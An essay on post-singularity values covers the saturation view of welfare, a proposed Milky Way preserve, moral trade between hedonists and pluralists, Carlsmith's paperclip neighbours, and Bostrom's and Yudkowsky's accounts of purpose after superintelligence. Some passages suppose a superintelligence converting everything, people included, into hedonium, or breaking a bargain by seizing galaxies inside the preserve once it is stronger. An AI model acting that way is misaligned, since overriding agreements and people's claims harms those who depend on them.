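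Someone unsure which theory is right can't just average the theories' scores, because the scores share no unit, like those of the cellist's old and new selves. She could set extinction at 0 and the best possible future at 1 on every theory, but then the size of the universe would affect how much the linear theory counts. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under her rule, that discovery would have made the linear theory count for less than a billionth as much as before in choices about a few planets, and it is hard to see why news about distant galaxies should do that.

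### When copies count for less

MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney developed a theory that addresses Yudkowsky's first example, the endlessly repeated experience. *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), which sets out the theory, compares a world of very many excellent and very different lives with a world of the same size that contains only copies of the best of those lives. Most people prefer the varied world, but almost every formal theory of how to value populations ranks the world of copies higher.

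If everyone in the varied world were made as well off as its best-off person, that would surely be an improvement. The improved world would have the same levels of welfare as the world of copies. So if only levels of welfare matter, the two are equally good, and the world of copies is better than the original varied world. On the saturation view, this conclusion doesn't follow, because levels of welfare aren't all that matters.

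In its simplified form, the theory places kinds of experience on a board of nine squares, like the one for noughts and crosses, with similar kinds next to each other. An experience spreads its welfare equally over its own square and the squares that touch it. A square that has received a total welfare of x adds

x / (x + 1)

to the value of the world. One unit therefore adds 0.5, three add 0.75 and ninety-nine add 0.99, but no amount ever adds a full 1. The theory counts bad experiences separately in the same way and subtracts them.

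Suppose that hedonium provides 48 units of welfare, all of one kind, from the middle of one side of the board. It reaches six squares with 8 units each, so the world's value is 6 × 8/9 ≈ 5.33. Now divide the same 48 units equally between the four corners. The corner squares receive 3 units each, the side squares 6 each and the centre 12, for a value of

4 × 3/4 + 4 × 6/7 + 12/13 ≈ 7.35

Even a billion times as much uniform hedonium would be worth less than 6, so the small varied world would always be better. In the full theory, one kind of experience reaches only a tiny part of an enormous landscape, so uniform hedonium looks far worse than it does here. Barely pleasant experiences never spread beyond the centre square, so any number of McTaggart's oysters would be worth less than 1.

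Forethought supports the theory by appealing to what people want for themselves. Someone who could live for an extremely long time would probably rather have many different wonderful experiences than relive the best one, even if she could never get bored. A hedonist might reply that this is less persuasive about separate lives than about a single one, because no one lives through all the lives in a varied world to enjoy the variety. In a reply to readers, MacAskill accepts that variety needn't benefit anybody. He says the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and that anyone who thinks art or nature matters apart from its benefits to people has to make a similar claim.

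The theory fixes only one of the three omissions in *Value is Fragile*. It counts experiences, so a universe of unreal but highly varied bliss could still score very well. A superintelligence that accepted the theory would make every kind of hedonium it could think of instead of identical hedonium. *The Reified Referent*, whose writer cares more about reducing suffering than about increasing happiness, raises the concern that valuing variety may encourage people to widen the range of feelings instead of aiming for stability and perhaps tranquillity.

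The saturation view also has trouble with infinite worlds. If the universe is infinite, it may already contain infinitely many experiences of every kind. More experiences would then add no value, and nothing anybody did, even curing or starting a plague, could make the world better or worse. Forethought admits that we may well live in such a world. Simply adding up welfare leads to the same problem, since infinity plus one is still infinity.

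One reply uses hyperreal numbers, which include amounts greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. One more happy person would then improve even a full square by such an amount. That makes it better to cure the plague, but only as a tie-breaker, because any ordinary gain elsewhere on the board would outweigh the cure, however trivial it seemed. A reader of Forethought's summary raised a similar objection. If nobody had ever tasted an M&M, giving one to a single person could matter more than giving perfect bliss of a familiar kind to infinitely many people. A defender can say that an M&M tastes close to things people have already tasted, but then the result depends heavily on how someone draws the board.

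### A galaxy for people

If nobody can agree on what to do with the universe, people might divide it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that if hedonism were true, a superintelligence that did whatever was morally best might turn everything into hedonium, including us. He suggests letting it convert almost all of the accessible universe but keeping a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where people and animals could flourish for billions of years. He recognises that if the hedonists were right, this would fall slightly short of what morality required, but he is inclined to prefer it anyway.

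Bostrom reckoned that a hundred billion galaxies would be left for pleasure. That is a common rough figure for the number we can observe, but the expansion of the universe puts most of those beyond our reach, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's figure of 20 billion is more suitable. The preserve's share would be

1 / 100,000,000,000 = 0.000000001% on Bostrom's figure

1 / 20,000,000,000 = 0.000000005% on theirs

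The correction makes the hedonist's loss five times as large, but she still gets more than 99.99999999% of what she wanted. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, about twelve for each person now alive.

Sharing the future looks like a way to satisfy everyone while giving up very little, but several kinds of people could reject it. A strict hedonist might, because a tiny share of an enormous total is still an enormous amount. If a galaxy goes to people instead of hedonium, she considers the lost pleasure just as real as the pleasure she keeps. If she already controls everything, nobody can offer her anything to make up for the loss.

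Someone on the other side might reject it for a similar reason. If she thinks the value of rich human lives grows in proportion to their number, the bargain gives her one 20-billionth of what she hoped for. Hedonium may seem to her no better than paperclips. The preserve would much more easily satisfy someone with a bounded theory, or someone who mainly wants the people she loves to be safe. A supporter of the saturation view would need to know how many kinds of experience would fit into one galaxy.

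Other people would object to what happened outside the preserve. Anyone who gives priority to preventing suffering would want good evidence that the engineers hadn't confused wanting with liking. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention environmentalist views that most of the cosmos should be left as a permanent nature reserve.

### Trading with people who want something else

The bargain is a moral trade, in which people with different moral views exchange things so that each gets more of what she thinks is good. Such trades work best when the people care about different things. Suppose that without a deal, hedonists and pluralists would each control half the stars in every galaxy, including ours. The pluralists value g galaxies at g/(g + 1). Their half is equivalent to 10 billion galaxies and is worth almost exactly 1 to them, while 99 galaxies would be worth 0.99.

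The pluralists could give up all but 99 galaxies and lose only 0.01. This would nearly double the hedonists' pleasure. In return, the hedonists could leave the Milky Way and its neighbours, since they don't care where the bliss is, and let inspectors check their hedonium for suffering. If the pluralists value these concessions at more than 0.01, both sides gain.

If both sides value galaxies in direct proportion to their number, this kind of trade stops working, because every galaxy one side gains is an equal loss to the other. They might still find a use of matter that suits both. Suppose a civilisation of blissful people would be 60% as good as hedonium for the hedonists and 60% as good as the ideal future for the pluralists. Each side would prefer a universe full of such people to having its own ideal in half the universe. But on the invented power figures used earlier, Pearce's blissful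 minds are far less than 60% as good as hedonium, so the hedonists would rather have their half.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in MacAskill's collection, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether the future could be mostly great if only some people aimed at what is really best and bargained with everyone else. They don't rely on those people winning by force, since they see no reason to think that having the right moral views makes anyone better at fighting. They find trade more hopeful, but still think people are unlikely to reach a nearly ideal future by default.

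One problem they discuss is threats. Suppose a third group doesn't care about pleasure or pain but wants more galaxies. It could threaten to fill one galaxy with suffering unless the hedonists hand over ten. If the hedonists gave in, they would lose ten galaxies and encourage the group to make more demands. If they refused, the group might create a galaxy of torture that nobody wanted for its own sake. People who care intensely about suffering are the easiest to threaten in this way, so a system of trade that allowed threats could leave them worse off than no trade at all.

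Any bargain also has to last, but once one side is far stronger, it no longer needs the other's agreement. A hedonist superintelligence that expanded to the edge of the preserve might decide to take a galaxy inside it as well.

### Neighbours who like paperclips

Carlsmith argues that there are reasons to leave other people their share even when one could take it. He imagines people who like making paperclips, obey the law, help their neighbours and keep neat stacks of boxes in their gardens. Hardly anyone would think their strange hobby justified seizing the gardens, even if someone else could use the space better. People already tolerate neighbours who collect stamps or watch bad television.

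He then supposes that the paperclip lovers work so well that they gradually and legally become the most powerful group. They will use most of the galaxies for paperclips but leave everyone else safe, with far more room than anyone has today. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he insists that it is quite different from killing people and taking their things. Competing for empty galaxies is like two countries racing to settle uninhabited land, and it doesn't justify the kind of force a country may use against an invader.

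The distinction counts against a strict hedonist as much as against a paperclip maximiser, since both could put the atoms in a human body to a use they value more. Carlsmith thinks that decent people give some weight to what others want, even others whose values they don't share. He thinks that someone who woke up in a peaceful civilisation that made only paperclips, with no suffering and very little happiness, should probably leave it mostly alone. He would respect AI systems that have interests of their own in the same way, and would give them some say in the future alongside people.

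Restraint has limits, because nobody may torture a child in his own garden or digital minds on his own computer. So Carlsmith's view protects a cellist who wants to practise all day and a neighbour who wants to spend the day in bliss, but not the Babyeaters. Its implications are less clear for a galaxy where people have children who will suffer from illnesses that the neighbours could cure. If the parents refused the cure, someone would have to decide whether the galaxy belonged to them alone or also to their children.

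## How would people fare after a good singularity?

Suppose the cellist gets her share of the galaxy and the neighbours leave her alone. She is healthy and rich, and a superintelligence will do almost anything she asks. She still has to decide how to spend her time. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is mostly about this problem. He wrote it as a week of lectures by an older version of himself, whom a dean interrupts before he can reveal the meaning of life. Matthew Hammerton warns in his 2024 review that the book explores ideas without defending a central thesis, so its conclusions can be hard to pin down.

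### From full refrigerators to plastic people

Medieval peasants imagined a Land of Cockaigne where the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese. Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, remarks that people with full refrigerators and delivery apps have more or less reached it. But most of them still have jobs, whereas in a post-work world machines do nearly all the jobs and people live on what the machines produce. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would by now work fifteen hours a week. In *The path to utopia*, a 2024 interview with Spencer Greenberg, Bostrom roughly estimates that they work only about a quarter less than in Keynes's day, because they have mostly chosen to buy more rather than work less.

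Bostrom doesn't think the end of paid work is a very deep problem. Children and pensioners live without jobs, and schools could teach people to enjoy conversation, nature and sport instead of preparing them for employment. He is more troubled by what he calls a post-instrumental world, in which human effort has no practical use even at home. The cellist could go running, but tiny machines could condition her muscles while she sleeps. She could study Greek, or a superintelligence could write it into her brain. An AI might be so good with children that she would slightly harm her daughter whenever she looked after the girl herself.

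In a plastic world, people can also reshape their own bodies, moods and desires at will. The cellist could then accept offer A, B or C at any time, or make any other change they can think of. Bostrom told Greenberg that practical needs are like an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape. Without those needs, he thinks, people might get terribly bored, or cure their boredom by turning themselves into "pleasure blobs".

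He uses "purpose" to mean something worthwhile that a person has to work at for some time, using her various abilities. Plenty of worthwhile things would remain in a post-instrumental world, but nobody would have to work at them. Today, a doctor who treats a dying patient can make the difference between his living and dying. If a machine would have cured him anyway, she contributes nothing, and if it would have hurt him less, she makes things slightly worse by insisting on treating him herself. In *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, an interview with the Swiss news site Watson, Bostrom says that many people base their self-esteem on providing for a family or having skills that others need. They could lose this source of self-esteem even if they had everything else they wanted.

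### Five defences

Bostrom has five "rings of defence" against this sort of futility, and the first is pleasure. He suspects it may be the most important good in a solved world, though there is little of interest to say about it. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Deep Utopia* gives the example of someone walking through the woods at sunrise with the joy she felt at her first child's birth and the excitement Einstein felt when he first glimpsed relativity. Bostrom expects people who sneer at such pleasure might change their minds if they tried it, though their approval would be open to the same doubt as the upgraded cellist's gratitude.

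His next defence is what he calls experience texture, meaning that the pleasure accompanies something worth attending to. The cellist could listen to Bach and follow every line at once, or understand a proof that no human can follow today. In some traditional pictures of heaven, likewise, the blessed contemplate God and feel love and happiness as a result.

People can also do things for their own sake. Smith, in *The Times of Israel*, lists Bostrom's suggestions of birdwatching, sandcastles and witty banter, and mentions a friend of Bostrom's who goes to conferences on all kinds of subjects and never seems bored. Some pleasures last better than others. A reader may get most of what she can from Shakespeare in a few decades, but Bostrom thinks her 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier.

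Someone who wants to strive for something can give herself an artificial purpose. A golfer's goal, for example, is to get the ball into the hole using only clubs, so carrying it there by hand wouldn't achieve the goal. The cellist could likewise set out to learn the Bach suites without neurotechnology.

Other people can give the cellist purposes that she didn't invent. If her daughter is getting married and wants her to play, and she wants her daughter to be happy, a flawless robot is no substitute. Greenberg's example is a wedding speech, which may disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, however good it is. Similarly, a family that sent robots to carry out its rituals would hardly be keeping up its traditions. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom says that relationships are among the sources of purpose most likely to survive. A robot parent might be better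 at every task and indistinguishable from the real one, but something would still be lost if the child's relationship with that particular person ended. Bostrom also expects some demand for human priests, prostitutes and politicians.

Bostrom adds that people may come to notice what he calls quiet values, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars hidden by daylight, because illness and injustice now rightly take most of our attention. The quiet values people would notice might turn out to be rather minor.

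### Is an invented purpose good enough?

Alexander finds the social solution "a little gimmicky". In his version, one person promises to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb benefits someone. She agrees because giving the climber a purpose gives her one too. But in a plastic world, the climber could ask her to edit out her sadness, and they could both stay at home; if she refused, he would be climbing to spare her a sadness she had chosen to keep.

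The wedding isn't open to quite the same objection, because the daughter didn't adopt her wish to keep her mother busy, and she would probably be hurt if someone suggested she get rid of it. So Bostrom's defence seems to work best for people who already care about one another and have something in common to look after. It offers little to a lonely man who would have to ask a stranger to need him.

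Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows exactly how much a given person can lift. If a computer could predict this perfectly from genes and training plans, the contest among the most gifted lifters would come down to who never missed a session, and someone might lose because he went to his mother's funeral. If athletes have robot bodies, the richest owner presumably wins. Officials could forbid this, but an unfair advantage is hard to define once people can choose every feature of their bodies.

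Chess suggests that he is partly wrong. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and people still play and follow human tournaments, so they don't seem to mind that a machine could do better. But chess players still can't tell in advance which of them will win. If a machine could predict the result, they might have to agree not to ask it.

A purpose may also need real danger. Alexander liked without reservation only the book's brief references to places where utopia is suspended and nobody will rescue a climber who falls. He asks what should happen if she lies dying in a crevasse and shouts that she has changed her mind. She could agree on a safe word beforehand, but some climbers might feel that this spoiled the climb. The Russian nobleman's document raised the same question of whether a person may bind her later self. Politics, which Alexander mentions but Bostrom hardly discusses, may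 be one of the better sources of purpose. A superintelligence could draft excellent rules for the mountain, but people who let it decide everything would no longer govern themselves.

Some philosophers think a meaningful life requires more than purposes of this kind. According to Hammerton, Thaddeus Metz holds that a person must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, which she can't do if her efforts make no difference. Bostrom replies that she could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have better opportunities for this than anyone has now. A frail grandmother who can no longer do anything for her family may well have a meaningful afternoon with them. But it probably matters to her that she once brought them up, and people born after a good singularity might have nothing like that to look back on.

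### What fun theory asks for

Yudkowsky had worked on the same problem in his fun theory essays of December 2008 and January 2009. He wanted people to have something better than amusements to fill the time. *High Challenge* considers a computer game that the player can win by pressing a button. Winning is the aim of the game, but hardly anybody would enjoy playing it that way. He concluded that progress should replace dull work with better work, without removing difficulty altogether. People can care about how they reach a result as well as about the result and how it feels. Bostrom similarly thinks we should look for the best trajectory instead of the best state.

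They disagree more about games. In *Emotional Involvement*, Yudkowsky objected to a future of splendid computer games because nothing in them has lasting consequences, so life would become a series of unconnected episodes. He would probably think golf was a pleasant hobby for the cellist but too little to live for. He wanted her to face challenges that affected the rest of her life and the people around her.

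He also wanted life to keep getting better. People soon get used to improvements, so that a new sports car seems ordinary after a month. *Continuous Improvement* asks whether someone could stay ahead of this by improving her life faster than she adapts to it. That could become expensive. Suppose a mind starts with one kilogram of matter and must double its resources every century to keep enjoying itself more. The Milky Way has a mass of very roughly 10⁴² kilograms, and

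2¹⁴⁰ ≈ 10⁴²

so the mind would need the whole galaxy after 14,000 years. Another twenty billion galaxies would last it only about 3,400 years more. The doubling time is invented, but a longer one would merely postpone the problem. To keep improving indefinitely, she would have to get more out of the same resources, as a musician does when she plays better on the same cello.

Novelty is less likely to run out, at least for a mind that keeps growing. *Complex Novelty* gives the example of the busy beaver problem, which is to find the longest time a program of a given size can run before it stops. Mathematicians have proved that no single method solves this for every size, so there will always be something new to discover, though such problems may not interest the cellist. Bostrom told Bi that people with very long lives might want to ration their discoveries. They could leave a mystery unsolved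 for centuries, as they might save a rare bottle of champagne, even though a superintelligence could explain it the same day.

Yudkowsky's remaining demand is that people steer their own lives. *Free to Optimize* compares a good future with a good legal system, whose laws are stable enough for people to plan around. Suppose the cellist is about to move to a village that she will hate. An AI could spare her an unhappy year by quietly getting somebody else to buy the house, but if it did this with every decision, very little in her life would be up to her. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence might improve the rules of the world and then mostly leave people alone. For example, it could make fatal accidents impossible but still let people move to villages they will dislike, though somebody would have to decide which misfortunes to prevent and which to allow.

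Even a superintelligence that left people alone might make them feel unimportant. *Amputation of Destiny* complains that in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, the lion Aslan does the work that matters while the children look on. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live happily under the care of vastly superior Minds. He thought people with human emotions shouldn't have to compete with superintelligences on equal terms. Designers could keep the superintelligences out of human affairs or create people who didn't mind being overshadowed.

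### Why not remove the need?

That last possibility shows how easily upgrades could remove the whole problem. If the cellist never got bored, she could play the same minuet for ninety years without needing anything new, and if she had no wish to matter, she wouldn't mind that a machine could do everything better. One evening's surgery would then replace all of Bostrom's defences and Yudkowsky's proposals. But those proposals are meant to give people challenge, novelty and control over their lives, and after the surgery she wouldn't want any of these.

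As with Offer C, whether this would be a loss depends on whether such things are good for her only because she wants them. If they are, removing the craving is like curing an itch, and she loses nothing. If they aren't, it is more like taking away a starving man's appetite, which wouldn't help him much because he would still need food. Boredom is currently useful in the same way as hunger, since it gets people to learn things that may later help them get food. After a good singularity it would have no such use, so its defenders have to say, as critics of hedonism do, that a varied and active life is better in itself.

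According to Alexander, Bostrom suggests that people who had exhausted all possible art could adjust their sense of what is interesting so that they noticed finer distinctions, much as a wine taster trains her palate. But if the cellist were altered to find any two shades of beige fascinatingly different, she wouldn't have discovered that beige was interesting. Engineers could also give her a feeling of profound meaning, since people already report one from some drugs. Alexander worries that she might then be wrong to feel that her life was full of meaning.

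Changing the need seems sensible in some milder cases. A retired surgeon who can't enjoy his garden because nobody needs him there might be glad to care less about being useful. The *Book review* on the Bayesian Investor blog notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and says Bostrom should have made more of this. Loosening that attachment through years of meditation would meet Ammann's test, since the person could stop at any time. Instant surgery wouldn't, and a woman who can't be bored has also lost one of the feelings that might have helped her notice that something had gone wrong.

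Alexander also considers the opposite edit. Someone who had learned the secrets of weightlifting, or whether there is a God, could have doctors erase the knowledge and lower her IQ to 100 so that she couldn't work it out again. She could even forget her old life and be born on Corsica in 1769 as Napoleon. People would keep their need for struggle and live in a world rebuilt to satisfy it. The real 18th century included many people who were cold, hungry or dying of smallpox, but Alexander also imagines improved versions, including one in which Napoleon invades Cancún instead of Russia.

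### Living next door to the upgraded

Suppose the cellist turns down every offer while most of her neighbours accept Offer A. She would be no poorer, since everyone has plenty after a good singularity. In some ways she might find it easier to keep busy, because an unenhanced mind has hundreds of books left to read that an enhanced one would find obvious. Her neighbours would still face the problem of purpose. Unless they became superintelligent themselves, a superintelligence would do everything better than they could, so nobody would need them either. They would, however, have richer experiences and harder puzzles to choose from.

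A person who declined to upgrade while others did would probably lose status. Status is a positional good: one person can have more of it only if somebody else has less. In Bostrom's example, two billionaires each want the longest yacht in the world, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. Upgrades are similar when people want them in order to get ahead. A person who upgrades alone moves up, but if a thousand competitors all upgrade, their average rank stays at 500.5, even though they may have altered their minds profoundly.

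One remedy is to compete in smaller groups. In *Dunbar's Function*, Yudkowsky argued that people now suffer from comparing themselves with the best in a world of billions. Only one person can be the best cellist among 8 billion, but if people lived in communities of 150 and cared mainly about those, there would be room for

8,000,000,000 / 150 ≈ 53 million

best cellists. Unenhanced musicians could hold their own concerts, much as boxers fight in weight classes. This would work as long as they didn't spend the evening watching the upgraded ones instead.

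Losing company might hurt more. If a woman's daughter upgrades and she doesn't, the daughter may love her as much as before and still find her conversation slow. Bostrom's remarks to Bi about parents offer some comfort, because people value particular relationships and don't replace a mother with whoever is most amusing. But many affectionate families already run out of things to say to each other during visits. Upgraded people could also lose touch with one another if they upgraded at different speeds or in different directions.

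AI companions could fill the gap for either group. A friend of Greenberg's told him she still preferred discussing her problems with him rather than with an AI, which made him wonder whether she still would next year. It matters to him that whoever he talks to is conscious. Bostrom thinks people might stop asking about this once they were used to such companions, and that some of the companions might be conscious anyway. In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky argued against giving people perfect, mindless lovers, because human romance is one of the most complicated things people do, and replacing it with something easier would make them simpler. On that view, an unenhanced mother and a brilliant daughter who have to work at understanding each other may have something that neither would get from a machine.

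The cellist could come under severe pressure to follow her neighbours even if nobody forces her. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. Suppose people decide whether to upgrade in the same way. One person will upgrade alone, another will after one other person has, another after two, and so on up to 99. Each upgrade prompts the next until all 100 people have upgraded, although only one of them wanted to do so whatever the others did. If the person who needed one example had needed two, the process would have stopped after a single upgrade. Two communities with almost identical opinions could therefore end up with very different numbers of upgraded people, and neither outcome would be good evidence of what most members wanted.

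Even a person who refuses an upgrade may enjoy her life less because it is on offer. *Harmful Options* compares this to a game in which an easier route is always visible, so a player who never takes it still has to keep deciding not to. After a bad practice session, the cellist would know that she could play perfectly by morning. Alexander wonders whether a deep utopia would have its own Amish, who would do heavy farm work and go hungry if the corn failed. Such a community could keep the offers out of sight and give its members company in refusing them. Letting children go hungry would be harder to defend, since they hadn't chosen the farm and a machine could feed them in seconds. A less strict community might ban neurotechnology but accept food from machines.

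### People who no longer have the problem

Bostrom may be worrying about a need for purpose that later people won't have. The Bayesian Investor review argues that he focuses too much on the values of the people who now debate utopia and AI, and that these values are mostly recent adaptations to present conditions. The reviewer expects his own feelings about purpose to change greatly if he lives for millions of years. He also suspects that some critics of utopia belong to an elite that knows how to succeed today and fears losing its position.

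There is some truth in this. The English gentleman in Alexander's review, who walks his dog, plays snooker and reads Jane Austen by the fire, doesn't seem to be in despair, and for much of history people of his class thought it rather vulgar to need a job. Academics, who have spent their lives being praised for solving problems, may be unusually upset by a world without any. But the gentleman had tenants and a family, and probably served as a local magistrate, so other people still needed him. Wanting to be needed seems much more common than wanting a career, and the critics' motives don't affect whether their objections are sound.

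In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis thinks it is a fantasy that *Homo sapiens* would rule a solved universe with desires that evolved on the African savanna, because anyone who lived to see such a world would change and would want to. She thinks most of its inhabitants would be other kinds of minds, and she wonders what world Bostrom is really writing about.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who tries to plan the cellist's next million years, but it is less damaging if we ask only about her first fifty. She would enter the plastic world with her present needs and have to choose what to change, and she can't base a sensible choice on the fact that she will be different afterwards. Bostrom told Greenberg that he hopes the book will help whoever eventually has to deliberate about the future to do so generously and with an open mind. If people will drift away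 from their present values anyway, the direction in which they start may matter a good deal.

### Competition

Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) doubts that the problem will arise, because he doesn't expect the plastic world to last. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, he points out that even superb technology can't give everybody first place or let everybody control everybody else. Reproduction is the more serious difficulty. If some AI systems pass on their traits and copy themselves faster than they die, their numbers grow exponentially, and everyone else has to compete with them for resources, including those who don't want descendants.

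Space is large, but it doesn't grow fast enough to help for long. Suppose a population doubles every century while its territory expands in all directions at almost the speed of light. Between the years 10,000 and 11,000, the territory's radius grows by a tenth, so its volume increases by a factor of

1.1³ ≈ 1.33

while the population increases by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Anyone who wanted to turn a mountain into sweets would find that thousands of other superintelligences had plans for it. Schwitzgebel doesn't predict that they would all be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation. But there would be plenty left to strive for, and nobody need be like a bored, spoiled child.

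This would solve the problem for superintelligences, who could work and bargain for what they wanted. It would help the cellist much less, because she can't compete with a superintelligence for land. She would either depend on a protector or lose her garden. Scarcity might give her urgent things to do, but poverty does that too, and few people recommend poverty for that reason. If she upgraded in order to compete, she would be doing it because she had to, and the singularity would no longer be a good one in the sense used here.

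People might prevent this by agreeing to limit reproduction. Schwitzgebel thinks such agreements are probably unstable, because a single lineage that broke the agreement could start the race again. A sufficiently powerful authority could prevent that, but everyone would lose some freedom to have as many children or copies as they liked. The Bayesian Investor review criticizes *Deep Utopia* for raising population pressure without enough analysis to show how uncomfortable the necessary trade-offs would be.

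### How much does purpose weigh?

Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom never explains how to weigh one good against another. Bostrom may be right that beauty and pleasure could make up for less meaning, but readers need to know how much of them it would take. Bostrom did tell Greenberg that getting rid of the bad things in human and animal life might be reason enough to want a solved world, even without adding positive goods.

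He has since put more emphasis on death. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* describes the calculation in his 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in any year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level for ever, their remaining life expectancy would be

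1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years

and about half of them would still be alive after a thousand. This is arithmetic about an imagined treatment, and no clinical evidence suggests that anyone can produce it. Bostrom nonetheless called a similar figure a conservative lower bound, because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections.

Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* quotes a 2026 Wired interview in which Nick Bostrom calls himself "a fretful optimist". He argues that people now alive might live longer on average if someone builds advanced AI, even if it is quite likely to go wrong, since without it they will all die anyway. The interviewer, Steven Levy, objected that if AI kills everybody, nobody else will be born. Bostrom replied that his paper considers only what is best for people who already exist. That is a large restriction,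 and the argument is about whether to take the risk at all, whereas in a good singularity the risk has already paid off.

If people live very long lives after a good singularity, finding a purpose would be both harder and less urgent. A hobby that would fill a retirement may not fill a thousand years, but people would also have no need to hurry. A cellist could spend a century playing Bach badly in her own way and another finding out whether she liked mathematics. She could put off altering her capacity for boredom until she had tried everything else.
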